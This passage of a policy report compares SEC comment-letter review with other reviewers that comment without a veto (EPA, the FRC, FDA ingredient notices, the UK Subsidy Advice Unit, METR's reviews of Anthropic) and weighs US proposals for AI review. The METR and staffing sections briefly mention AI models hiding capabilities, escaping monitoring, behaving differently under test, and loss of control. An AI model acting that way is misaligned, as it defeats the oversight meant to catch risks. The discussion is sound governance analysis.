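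SEC staff sent fewer comment letters, to fewer companies, in the year to June 2025, after two years of higher volumes, according to Mayer Brown's *Fewer Comment Letters, Sharper Focus* (2025). A group of law professors who call themselves the Shadow SEC blamed staff cuts for a "dramatic, and worrisome, decline". But Jenkins's *SEC Review* (2025) also quotes Usvyatsky, who thought the cause was hard to identify because outsiders can't see how many reviews staff carried out or how they chose which issues to raise.

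The delay in publishing letters is clearer. Usvyatsky found that the time staff took to release letters after closing a review rose from 28 days in April 2025 to 100 days in August, before the autumn shutdown lengthened the delay further. One supervisor told GAO that a manager had cut their team's target for disclosure reviews by 20% that year because staff had left, though the supervisor may have worked in another division that reviews filings.

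The SEC has had trouble tracking its staff's review work. According to LawCast's *The Division of Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review and Comment Process* (2018), the inspector general evaluated the comment process in September 2017 and recommended corrections. Corporation Finance was then building a system to automate small tasks, such as telling members of a review team what stage a filing had reached. Five years later, a contractor still found inconsistent methods for monitoring workloads and documenting reviews. In 2025 the inspector general's auditors found that Corporation Finance and another division relied on four computer systems with some overlapping functions and data. A new regulator could avoid many of these problems by recording the hours spent on each review from the start.

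### What happens when staff are busy

The same reviewers divide their time between deal filings and annual reports, and a company with a deal waiting has more reason to press for a quick answer. *The Role of External Regulators in Mergers and Acquisitions*, which covers 2,527 deals announced between 2005 and 2017, found that the SEC commented on about 31% of them. Its comment letters contained an average of 18.3 comments, yet staff and companies resolved them in 27.5 days, compared with Deloitte's average of 48 days. The two samples differ, but the gap is consistent with staff handling urgent filings first.

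*Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2019) linked unexpected surges in deal reviews to lower-quality comment letters in the staff's other reviews. These surges are hard to plan for because staff cannot know months ahead when companies will decide to merge or go public.

The annual busy season seems to harm review less. More than 70% of companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports arrive at about the same time. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) found that busy staff sent fewer letters and took longer to send them, but concentrated on the most severe cases of non-compliance. It found no evidence that they missed more of the serious problems.

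These results are compatible if staff can prepare for a predictable peak but not for a sudden one. AI developers would give reviewers both predictable and unpredictable work. Annual framework reviews and quarterly risk summaries would arrive on a known schedule, but a new model could arrive whenever its developer thought it was ready, or shortly after a competitor released one.

The choice of reviewer matters too. *Styles of regulators* (Do and Zhang, 2017) found that individual SEC staff members had surprisingly large effects on the content of letters, how much they cost companies to resolve and the quality of companies' later reporting, even though SEC reviewers have similar training and the agency works to keep them consistent. A team of nine AI reviewers with very different backgrounds would probably vary more, and one person could determine how strictly a whole subject is reviewed.

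### The cost to companies

Companies also spend time on comment letters. The kinds of company most likely to receive a letter, such as those with weak governance, also tend to receive more extensive comments and to need more work to resolve them. Comments on accounting are particularly time-consuming, largely because questions about how to classify an item or estimate its fair value take longer to settle.

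Some critics think parts of the process are no longer worth the effort. In a January 2025 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Alexander Platt argued that the original justification for the SEC's review of companies going public no longer applied.

A frontier developer could easily spare the staff to answer letters. If it received seven reviews a year and spent 200 hours on each, both of which are assumed figures, the work would take 1,400 hours, a little less than one full-time employee works in a year. But the best answers about dangerous capabilities would come from the people who test for them, and writing those answers would take time away from testing. A reviewer should therefore be reluctant to ask questions out of mere curiosity.

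### An estimate for AI

Nobody has run a comment process for safety frameworks, so every input to a staffing estimate has to be an assumption. The calculation itself is simple:

reviewers = developers × documents per developer × hours per document ÷ hours per reviewer

If ten developers each file seven documents a year, there are 70 documents to review. Each developer's seven might be a framework, four quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports on two new models. A first reading might take 150 hours, including a colleague's check, and a second round, in which the reviewer studies the reply and writes again, might take another 60. On these assumptions, review takes 14,700 hours a year, or about 9.2 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each.

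The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The ranges are also guesses.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 5 to 15 | 4.6 to 13.8 |
| Documents per developer each year | 7 | 4 to 12 | 5.3 to 15.8 |
| Hours for a first reading | 150 | 50 to 400 | 4.8 to 20.1 |
| Hours for a second round | 60 | 20 to 120 | 7.4 to 11.8 |
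| Hours per reviewer each year | 1,600 | 1,400 to 1,800 | 10.5 to 8.2 |

The time for a first reading matters most because it is so uncertain. Fifty hours might be enough for a framework that had barely changed since the previous year, while 400 might be too few if the reviewer wanted to examine the raw results of a developer's biological tests. At the SEC's average of about 95 hours per review, including all rounds, reviewing AI frameworks would take only about four staff. But SEC staff check most filings against established accounting standards, while reviewers of AI frameworks would often have to work out what a good answer looked like.

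Doubling the number of developers or the number of documents per developer would double the staff required, and doubling the time for a first reading would increase it by about 70%. The number of developers is fairly easy to predict, and the regulator can partly control the number of documents. If it read only the frameworks and the reports on new models, there would be three documents per developer and the team would need about four people.

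The estimate probably overstates the number of reviewers needed, because it gives every document a second round. The SEC's average of 1.4 letters per review means that at most about 40% of the reviews in that average went beyond one letter. If the same share of AI reviews needed a second round, the team would shrink to between seven and eight. The estimate also leaves out managers, lawyers and people to handle redactions and records requests, who would add to the total.

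Errors in several assumptions could also add up. The regulator would need one reviewer if every input were at the favourable end of its range, and about 67 if every input were at the unfavourable end. Even 67 is only about a quarter of the staff who remained in the SEC's review programme after the departures of 2025.

#### Using AI to read the documents

AI could reduce the hours staff spend on review, but there is little evidence from the SEC of how much. In 2022 a contractor recommended using machine learning and AI to assign filings to staff, screen registration statements from repeat filers and document annual report reviews. Many of its recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General, although the division had taken some steps.

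Only 24 of the 109 reviewers who answered the inspector general's survey thought that the review process could be automated in whole or in part. When asked to explain, however, 49 of 91 gave examples of tasks that software could take over, such as searching SEC systems for relevant information and calculating financial ratios. They insisted that software could not replace people in work that required professional judgement.

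Current models are far more capable than those available in 2022. They could compare a developer's new framework with the old one, find promises the developer had quietly dropped and check its claims against its earlier letters. This might bring many first readings close to the 50-hour end of the range. But the best models come from the companies under review. A regulator that used one developer's model to assess that developer, or to read a rival's confidential test results, would draw complaints. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, with somewhat weaker performance.

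### Why nine people may not be enough

Nine reviewers would be enough only if they were interchangeable. SEC staff come closer to this than AI reviewers would. The SEC's *Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act Inventories* (2026) list 144 attorney posts and 112 accountant posts for Corporation Finance in Washington alone. If an accountant leaves, a colleague can usually take over the files, and the SEC can recruit from a large profession.

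An AI team would need people who understood biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the security of model weights and how to test models that might behave differently when they detect a test. A team of nine would have only one expert in some of these subjects, and would lose that expertise if the person left. The SEC has this problem even with more than 4,000 employees. One employee told GAO that the agency had many "single points of failure" in key areas of expertise, and 33 of the 61 employees GAO interviewed said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them.

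#### Pay

The SEC pays well for a government agency. In fiscal 2024 it spent about $228,000 per full-time employee on pay, or $315,000 with benefits, calculated from figures in its budget request. Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers far more, especially in shares, and a state agency might struggle to match even the SEC. Some people would accept lower pay for work they thought important, particularly for a year or two, but a regulator that relied on short stays would keep losing the staff who knew about earlier reviews.

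#### Conflicts of interest

The people best qualified to question a developer's tests have often worked for a developer. They may own its shares, have friends there or hope to return. The regulator could make new staff sell their shares and bar them from reviewing a former employer for, say, two years, but recusals are hard to cover in a small team. If the only biologist came from Anthropic, nobody on the staff could properly review Anthropic's biological tests during that time. The regulator would need to hire a second biologist or borrow one from another agency.

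Banning reviewers from returning to the industry would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. It would also put off many good candidates, since frontier developers are among the few employers that want their skills. A shorter ban covering only the companies a person had reviewed might be a reasonable compromise, though in an industry with ten developers it could still rule out most of them.

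#### Releases weeks apart

The annual total also doesn't show peaks in the workload. Together, nine reviewers have about 280 working hours a week. If six developers released new models within the same fortnight, first readings alone would take 900 hours, so the team would need more than three weeks even if it did nothing else. One of the developers might have another model ready before the last letter went out. Finishing within the fortnight would take about 15 people.

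Such a backlog does less harm to developers when the regulator can comment but not veto, because they don't have to wait for the review. Some American proposals for review before release would similarly let a developer go ahead if the reviewer misses a deadline. But the delay harms the public instead, because a warning about a weak safeguard is less useful once millions of people are using the model. The work of Ege and colleagues suggests that a rush of releases would also lower the quality of letters on everything else. The regulator could limit this by reviewing frameworks thoroughly in quieter months, so that a new model raised fewer unfamiliar questions.

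### Who should pay

New York's law charges large developers for the cost of its AI office. The usual alternative is for a legislature to appropriate money from general taxes. The SEC combines the two, since Congress decides how much the agency may spend and fees on securities transactions cover the cost.

This arrangement protects taxpayers more than it protects the SEC. In fiscal 2025 the agency collected about $3.7 billion in fees but could not spend $1.5 billion of it because of a legal limit, according to figures published with the fiscal 2027 budget (White House, 2026). Fees also did not keep the SEC open during the 2025 shutdown, because it still needed Congress's permission to spend. For fiscal 2027 the agency asked for $1.9 billion, 11% less than its previous request, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026). Corporation Finance's spending would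 stay almost level, at about $179 million.

Money alone would not have prevented the SEC's staff losses in 2025. After the departures, the agency told Congress that its budget request for fiscal 2026 was about $100 million more than it expected to need. A new AI office could have ample fee income and still shrink if political leaders froze hiring or encouraged staff to leave.

Fees on developers still suit AI review, because the cost is small compared with the companies' revenues. In fiscal 2024 Corporation Finance spent about $430,000 per full-time employee, including overheads. At that rate, an AI office with nine reviewers and six other staff would need about $6.4 million a year, or $640,000 from each of ten developers. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that would count as a large developer under the state laws, would pay about 0.13% of its revenue. If the office had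 to spend $1 million per employee to attract the right people, the share would rise to 0.3%.

There is a federal precedent for charging a small group of companies in this way. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, funds its inspector general through assessments on the companies it regulates. The inspector general's office had the equivalent of 115 full-time employees in fiscal 2025, according to the White House.

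The main risk is that a developer paying a tenth of the budget, or much more if fees depend on size, will expect influence over the office. The SEC mostly avoids this problem because its fees come from trading across the whole market rather than from the companies whose reports its staff are questioning. A developer might also challenge its bill in court or complain that the office was inventing questions to justify its staff. A fixed fee formula would help, as long as a developer's bill didn't depend on its complaints or on how many letters it received.

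Funding the office through appropriations would remove its direct financial link to the companies, but developers could then lobby the legislature to cut its budget after an awkward letter. Fees set for several years at a time, with the legislature approving the total, would be harder to cut in retaliation. The law would also have to let the office pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants, or pay rules could prevent it from spending the fees on the people it needs.

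## Other reviewers that comment but cannot block

SEC staff ask whether a company has told investors enough. Some other reviewers without a veto go further and judge whether a plan or a safety claim is sound, as a reviewer of safety frameworks would have to. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UK's Subsidy Advice Unit comment on other public bodies' plans. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes to companies about their accounts, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responds to companies that have judged an ingredient safe. In AI, the nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

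### Environmental impact statements

Before a US federal agency takes a major action that could significantly harm the environment, such as approving a mine or a highway, it must write an environmental impact statement. The agency in charge, called the lead agency, normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then publishes a final version. Section 309 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970, requires EPA to comment in writing on other agencies' statements and publish its comments. The lead agency therefore cannot avoid EPA's review by not asking for it.

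EPA reviews each draft environmental impact statement for missing information and for significant harms that the lead agency could avoid or reduce. It then checks whether the final version takes its comments into account. EPA keeps the statements in a public database and makes its comments available too (EPA 2026).

The lead agency still makes the decision. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), a federal appeals court held that an agency need not follow EPA's comments "slavishly" and "just has to take them seriously". Government-wide regulations also required the lead agency to respond to substantive comments in its final statement, until the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) withdrew the regulations in 2025. The duty to reply now depends largely on each agency's own procedures. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided the same year,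 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices in environmental reviews. An agency that dismisses an EPA comment probably runs less risk in court than it used to.

#### The ratings

For decades EPA also graded each draft. Under its former review manual, EPA rated the project's effects on a four-step scale from "lack of objections" to "environmentally unsatisfactory", and separately rated the document's adequacy from 1 to 3. An agency that honestly described a very harmful project could therefore get the worst rating for the project and the best for the document. A reviewer of safety frameworks would need to make the same distinction, because a developer can write a clear and complete account of weak safeguards.

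EPA stopped giving ratings on 22 October 2018, when a senior official, Brittany Bolen, announced the change in a memo. Two groups asked EPA to keep the ratings until it had consulted the public, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Summary of NEPA Letter to EPA Acting Administrator Andrew Wheeler* (2018). NRDC, an environmental group, argued in *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* that people living near a project would now have to work through highly technical comments to learn how serious the threat was. This worry seems reasonable, since share prices took weeks to reflect what SEC staff had written in some of their letters. A grade is easy to understand, but a company would fight harder over it than over a written comment.

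#### Referral to the White House

If EPA's administrator finds a project unsatisfactory on public health, welfare or environmental grounds, EPA can refer it to the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). This gives EPA some leverage, because the lead agency then has to defend its project to the White House. CEQ can try to settle the dispute or make recommendations, but a referral does not itself stop the project.

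EPA has seldom used the power. It had made only two referrals when the Environmental Law Reporter published *Section 309 of the Clean Air Act Revisited* (1976), and Bolen's 2018 memo described future ones as "rare". EPA's *Referrals to the Council on Environmental Quality* (2026) kept the option but reserved it for cases where every reasonable effort to resolve the matter with the lead agency had failed. It also described the power as independent of any referral under the general environmental review law, so the withdrawal of CEQ's regulations did not end it.

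EPA's referral process would be hard to copy for AI because EPA and most of the agencies it comments on answer to the same president, who can settle their disputes. A regulator and a private developer have no common superior, so the nearest equivalent would be sending the dispute to a legislature or to a regulator with binding powers.

#### EPA's narrower role since June 2026

The Trump administration proposed repealing section 309 in 2018, according to NRDC. The section is still law, but EPA's leaders have since narrowed the reviews. In a June 2026 memo, *Clean Air Act Section 309 and National Environmental Policy Act Section 102(2)(C)*, EPA deputy administrator Fotouhi (2026) told staff that the agency had discretion not to comment on an action at all. Fotouhi also told them to cite the statute behind each issue they raised, to avoid "abstract questions of policy" and not to ask for analysis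 unrelated to an environmental statute. Yet Fotouhi acknowledges in the same memo that section 309 specifically requires EPA to review and comment on certain actions, which is hard to reconcile with a general freedom to stay silent.

Some of this advice would suit any reviewer. Fotouhi wants comments to be specific, to explain why any extra analysis matters and to make clear whether EPA is criticising the analysis or warning that the project may break the law. But a reviewer limited to what existing statutes cover could say little about an AI developer's danger threshold, since no statute sets one. A legislature that wanted candid comments on adequacy would have to require them in law, clearly enough for the requirement to survive a change of leadership.

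Nobody publishes a reliable current figure for how often lead agencies follow EPA's advice. In the 2000s, EPA set a target for agencies to mitigate 70% of the significant impacts it identified. That suggests EPA expected to succeed more often than not, though it both chose the impacts and judged the results.

### Letters on British company accounts

The FRC's Corporate Reporting Review team does the work most like that of the SEC's reviewers. It chooses annual reports to review partly by risk, and reviews some after complaints or for studies of a single topic. In the 2024/25 season it did 222 reviews, 38% of them on companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

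The FRC's routine reviews generally cover the accounts, the directors' report and the strategic report, in which a company describes its business and main risks, according to its *CRR Case Summaries and Entity-specific Press Notices*. SEC staff can meet their duty to review each company at least once every three years by reading little beyond the accounts and management's discussion of them. FRC reviewers therefore read more of each report they choose, but they review far fewer companies.

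If the FRC needs more information to understand a report, it sends a "substantive" letter and normally asks for a reply within 28 days. It can also send suggestions that need no reply. Companies usually cooperate, but when there appears to be a question about whether a company's accounts comply with the law, the Companies Act 2006 lets the FRC require the company, its officers or its auditor to provide documents and explanations. If they refuse, the FRC can go to court.

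The FRC can also ask a court to order the directors to revise defective accounts. It cannot order the revision itself, and 2021 proposals to give it that power have not become law. This answers part of Brito's complaint about agency threats, because a company that thinks the FRC is wrong can refuse to revise its accounts and make the FRC persuade a judge. A similar power to demand answers would be useful to an AI reviewer, but a court could not settle disputes in the same way. Judges can compare accounts with accounting standards, whereas the American state laws give them no standard for deciding whether a danger threshold is too high.

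#### What the FRC publishes

The FRC publishes much less than the SEC. It names the companies whose reviews it has closed and publishes short summaries of its substantive exchanges, but it doesn't routinely release the letters. The law restricts it from disclosing information it receives from a company, so it needs the company's consent even to publish a summary. It also doesn't reveal which reviews began with a complaint, presumably to protect complainants and to keep readers from assuming the company did something wrong.

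When a company makes a significant change because of a review, the FRC may ask it to mention the exchange in its next report. This is better for ordinary readers than the SEC's practice, because they can learn from the corrected accounts that a regulator prompted the change, without searching a separate archive. A reviewer of AI safety frameworks could ask for a similar note in a revised framework.

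#### Fewer queries and corrections

The FRC (2025) reports that a smaller proportion of reviews led to queries in 2024/25 than in previous years. There were also fewer restatements than in the previous three years, and fewer of them affected profit. The FRC concluded that the largest companies had maintained the quality of their reporting. The drop in restatements could also mean that reviewers asked easier questions or chose different companies, and the totals don't show how often a company rejected a point that the FRC pressed.

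The FRC also found that inconsistencies within the same annual report remained a significant reason for queries. A reviewer can find such inconsistencies without inside information. A reviewer of AI safety frameworks could similarly compare the tests a developer promises in its framework with those it reports for a new model.

### Ingredients that companies judge safe

American law normally requires a company to get the FDA's approval before it adds a new substance to food. Since 1958 the law has exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies and start selling it without telling the FDA.

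The company can choose to send the FDA a notice with its evidence. The FDA aims to respond within 180 days, which it can extend by 90, and gives one of three answers: it has no questions at this time about the company's conclusion, the notice does not provide a basis for that conclusion, or it has stopped its evaluation because the company withdrew the notice. The agency posts the notices and its responses online.

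A "no questions" letter is not an approval. The company remains responsible for the ingredient's safety, and the FDA can change its mind if new evidence appears. Food manufacturers still often want to see a letter before they buy an ingredient, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to submit. Frontier developers might come to value such a letter too, but they would probably advertise it as official proof of safety. The letter would therefore need to state what the reviewer had and had not examined.

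#### Withdrawn notices and missing ones

The option to withdraw is a serious weakness. If FDA scientists raise doubts, the company can ask them to stop before they reach an adverse conclusion, then continue to rely on its own judgement. In a 2014 report, the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that about one notice in five ended in rejection or withdrawal. It also identified 275 chemicals that 56 companies appeared to be marketing based on safety decisions the FDA had not reviewed.

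The FDA can do more than comment. If it concludes that an ingredient is not generally recognised as safe, it can treat the ingredient as an unapproved additive and act against food that contains it. In November 2010 it warned four makers of alcoholic drinks with added caffeine that the caffeine was an unsafe additive, and the products soon left the market. But the FDA can use this power only against ingredients it knows about.

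In 2022 hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish from the meal company Daily Harvest, some of them with liver damage. The company identified tara flour as the cause. The FDA had not evaluated the ingredient beforehand, and decided only in 2024 that it was an unapproved additive. Voluntary review will tend to attract companies that expect a favorable answer, and careless ones may never apply.

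In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to make these decisions without notice. The agency then put a proposal for mandatory notices on its regulatory agenda. Notification stays voluntary until a final rule takes effect. If the rule required companies to submit a notice but still let them sell the ingredient without a favourable answer, it would make the comment process compulsory without creating a veto. The FDA estimated in 2025 that it evaluated about 75 notices a year, so receiving many more could slow its answers.

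Voluntary submission matters less for AI where frameworks are already public, because a reviewer can comment on the published text without the developer's permission. The reviewer would still need a legal right to see the redacted parts and the test results behind them.

### Subsidies that need a report first

The UK's Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority, reviews subsidies that other public authorities plan to give. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a council or ministry must first assess its own proposal against a set of principles. It has to show, for example, that the subsidy addresses a real problem, is no larger than necessary and does more good than harm to competition and investment.

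For the largest or most sensitive subsidies, the authority must send this assessment to the unit before it pays anything. When the scheme began in January 2023, the main threshold was £10 million, with a lower one for sensitive industries such as steel. Ministers have since consulted on raising the main threshold. Authorities may also submit assessments of some smaller subsidies, and a minister can require them to submit others.

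Once the unit accepts a request as complete, it has 30 working days to publish a report. It evaluates the reasoning and evidence in the authority's assessment and may suggest improvements to the assessment or the subsidy, but it doesn't decide whether the subsidy is lawful. For instance, the unit might tell a council that its assessment didn't show why a company needed public money to build a factory.

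This is the government scheme most like what a reviewer of safety frameworks would do, because the unit examines someone else's argument that a plan is acceptable. It can find the argument weak without proving that the plan is harmful. A reviewer could likewise tell a developer that its tests did not support its claim of low risk, even without knowing how high the risk was.

The authority does not have to reply or follow the advice. After a mandatory review, it must wait five working days before giving the subsidy, but this gives the unit no veto because the wait applies whether or not the report is favourable. If the report exposed serious deficiencies, a minister can extend the wait by a few weeks. The extension is closer to a veto because it depends on what the reviewers found, but it only delays the subsidy.

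The main backstop is that competitors and others whose interests the subsidy affects can challenge it in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can overturn the decision and order the recipient to repay the money. A critical report gives challengers a list of weak points. The people at risk from an AI model would rarely have an equivalent right to challenge its release.

Authorities do not have to respond publicly to the unit's reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often they change a subsidy because of a report. Some probably improve the assessment and leave the subsidy unchanged. Requiring authorities to publish a short response, even one that rejects every suggestion, would make the unit's influence much easier to measure.

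### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks its models pose. In one section of its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument consisted of numbered claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds.

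In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

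No law required METR's review, and Anthropic decided what the reviewers would see. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Some of the examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this without publishing the examples, which is probably the most useful thing a reviewer with confidential access can do.

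Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, mostly to wording, and changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had no duty to publish a reply or accept the criticism.

#### Changes after earlier reviews

Earlier reviews give a better idea of whether Anthropic acts on METR's comments. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and a revision from 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision in substance. In May, METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to change a public report, this time on the risk that AI would automate research and development. Both times, it promised a further review if other changes to the public text materially affected its opinion.

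Anthropic was therefore willing to revise its documents, but the revisions did not always settle the disagreement. In METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. A count of accepted edits would not have shown this, since a company can accept many small corrections without strengthening its central argument.

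#### More access and more redactions

In October Anthropic announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Under the new terms it gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

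The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

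The October review has no redactions, unlike the November one, but METR had seen much less when it wrote the October review. A reviewer who learns more will usually have more to keep secret, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness unless readers also know how much the reviewer was able to see.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have influenced the decision, but the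 timing alone does not show that it did.

#### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the independence rules for financial auditors.

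METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can end a reviewer's access can do so just when the findings become most damaging. A government reviewer with a statutory right to documents would not have this problem, though it might struggle to match METR's expertise.

### The five cases beside SEC review

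The schemes differ most in how a document reaches the reviewer. EPA and the Subsidy Advice Unit can rely on a legal duty to submit documents, while the FDA and METR depend heavily on companies' cooperation. Only the FRC has a general power to compel answers to its questions. None of the five has a reliable published measure of how often people follow its advice, so the last column is rough. The SEC row covers only periodic reports, where staff have no offering to delay.

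| Reviewer | What triggers review | What it issues | Is a reply required? | What it publishes | Backstop | How often advice is followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | At least one review every three years, with extra reviews by risk | Comment letter, if staff have comments | No, but companies normally reply | Letters and replies, after the review ends | Enforcement if the company broke the law | More than 17% of cases in one sample led to an immediate amendment |
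| EPA | A federal environmental impact statement | Written comments, with ratings until 2018 | Depends on the lead agency's procedures | Its comments | Referral to CEQ; lawsuits by others | No current figure; EPA once aimed for mitigation of 70% of significant impacts |
| FRC | Selection by risk or topic, or a complaint | Letter with questions or suggestions | Yes, if the FRC uses its legal powers | Company names, and summaries with consent | Court order to revise the accounts | No overall rate; some reviews lead to restatements |
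| FDA | A company's voluntary notice | "No questions" letter, adverse answer or confirmation of withdrawal | No; the company can withdraw | Notices and responses | Action against an unapproved additive | Unknown; about one notice in five ended in rejection or withdrawal by 2014 |
| Subsidy Advice Unit | Mandatory for the largest subsidies, voluntary for some others | Report on the authority's own assessment | No | The report | Challenge in the Competition Appeal Tribunal | Unknown; authorities need not publish a response |
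| METR, October 2026 | Agreement with Anthropic | Review of one section of a risk report | No | The review, subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions | None | No rate; Anthropic revised reports around earlier reviews |

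## American proposals for AI review without a veto

METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress make developers submit to a government reviewer, but give the reviewer no power to block a release. Critics think the proposal is too weak for catastrophic risks, and the main bills before Congress now go further. The White House has been running its own reviews, which are officially voluntary.

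### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Developers now work with CAISI voluntarily, but the proposal would require them to give it their most capable models before public release. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with them in place.

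CAISI could recommend further safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. A statute would also set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The duty to publish a response goes further than anything SEC staff can demand about an annual report. But OpenAI doesn't say that the developer must give reasons. A developer could presumably comply by saying it had considered a recommendation and decided against it. Requiring only such a statement would be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than requiring an explanation, but the public would learn very little.

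OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, much as a company that expects to raise money has a reason to answer the SEC. The restriction would depend on whether the evaluation took place, not on what CAISI concluded, so it isn't a veto. It might also reduce the effect of a missed deadline, since a developer that released its model without an evaluation could still need one to sell to the government.

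CAISI would review models and their safeguards, whereas SEC staff review documents. Someone who tests a model can discover that a safeguard fails, which a reader of the developer's safety framework might never learn. But a test before public release comes after the developer has spent the money to build the model and has set a launch date. Testers also learn little about how the developer chose its danger thresholds, or what it lets its own staff do with unreleased models. A reviewer of frameworks could raise both questions months before such a test.

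OpenAI's blueprint would provide some of this oversight in other ways. Developers would publish frameworks, hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed them, and undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI. Those assessments would cover internal use of highly capable models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. But the blueprint does not specifically assign any official to read a framework and tell the developer that a threshold looks too high.

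### Harm that disclosure cannot undo

The most detailed criticism comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through the blueprint provision by provision and concluded that its "mandatory" evaluation was closer to advice. An evaluator that cannot withhold permission is in practice "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

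A developer that ignored CAISI's warning would have to disclose the warning and its response before the release, which might damage its reputation. After a disaster, it could be liable for the harm. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most of the blueprint but not for the worst risks. The developer could still go ahead with the release after disclosing the warning, and liability would not reverse an attack with a biological weapon or a loss of control over an AI system.

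The SEC can tolerate a good many mistakes because investors who lose money on a misleading filing can sue to get some of it back. Any attempt to copy the SEC for AI faces a serious problem, because lawsuits cannot compensate people who have been killed, and a developer could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. For example, a company worth $100 billion might consider a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Even a rational company that was certain of its liability would have too little reason to hold the model back.

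Khan concedes that the design works for most purposes. But safety frameworks under the state laws are about catastrophic risk, so a reviewer would spend nearly all its time on the cases where Khan thinks comment is weakest.

There are two partial answers. First, a reviewer can comment on a framework long before a dangerous model exists, when the developer can still easily fix a poor test or a weak security plan. Second, a veto helps only if the reviewer recognises the danger, and Khan points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. If CAISI missed such a danger, its official approval might make the public less careful.

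Neither addresses the case in which the reviewer correctly sees a catastrophe coming and the developer releases the model anyway. Someone, not necessarily the reviewer, needs the power to stop that release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out an emergency power that only senior federal officials in named offices could use. Their order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

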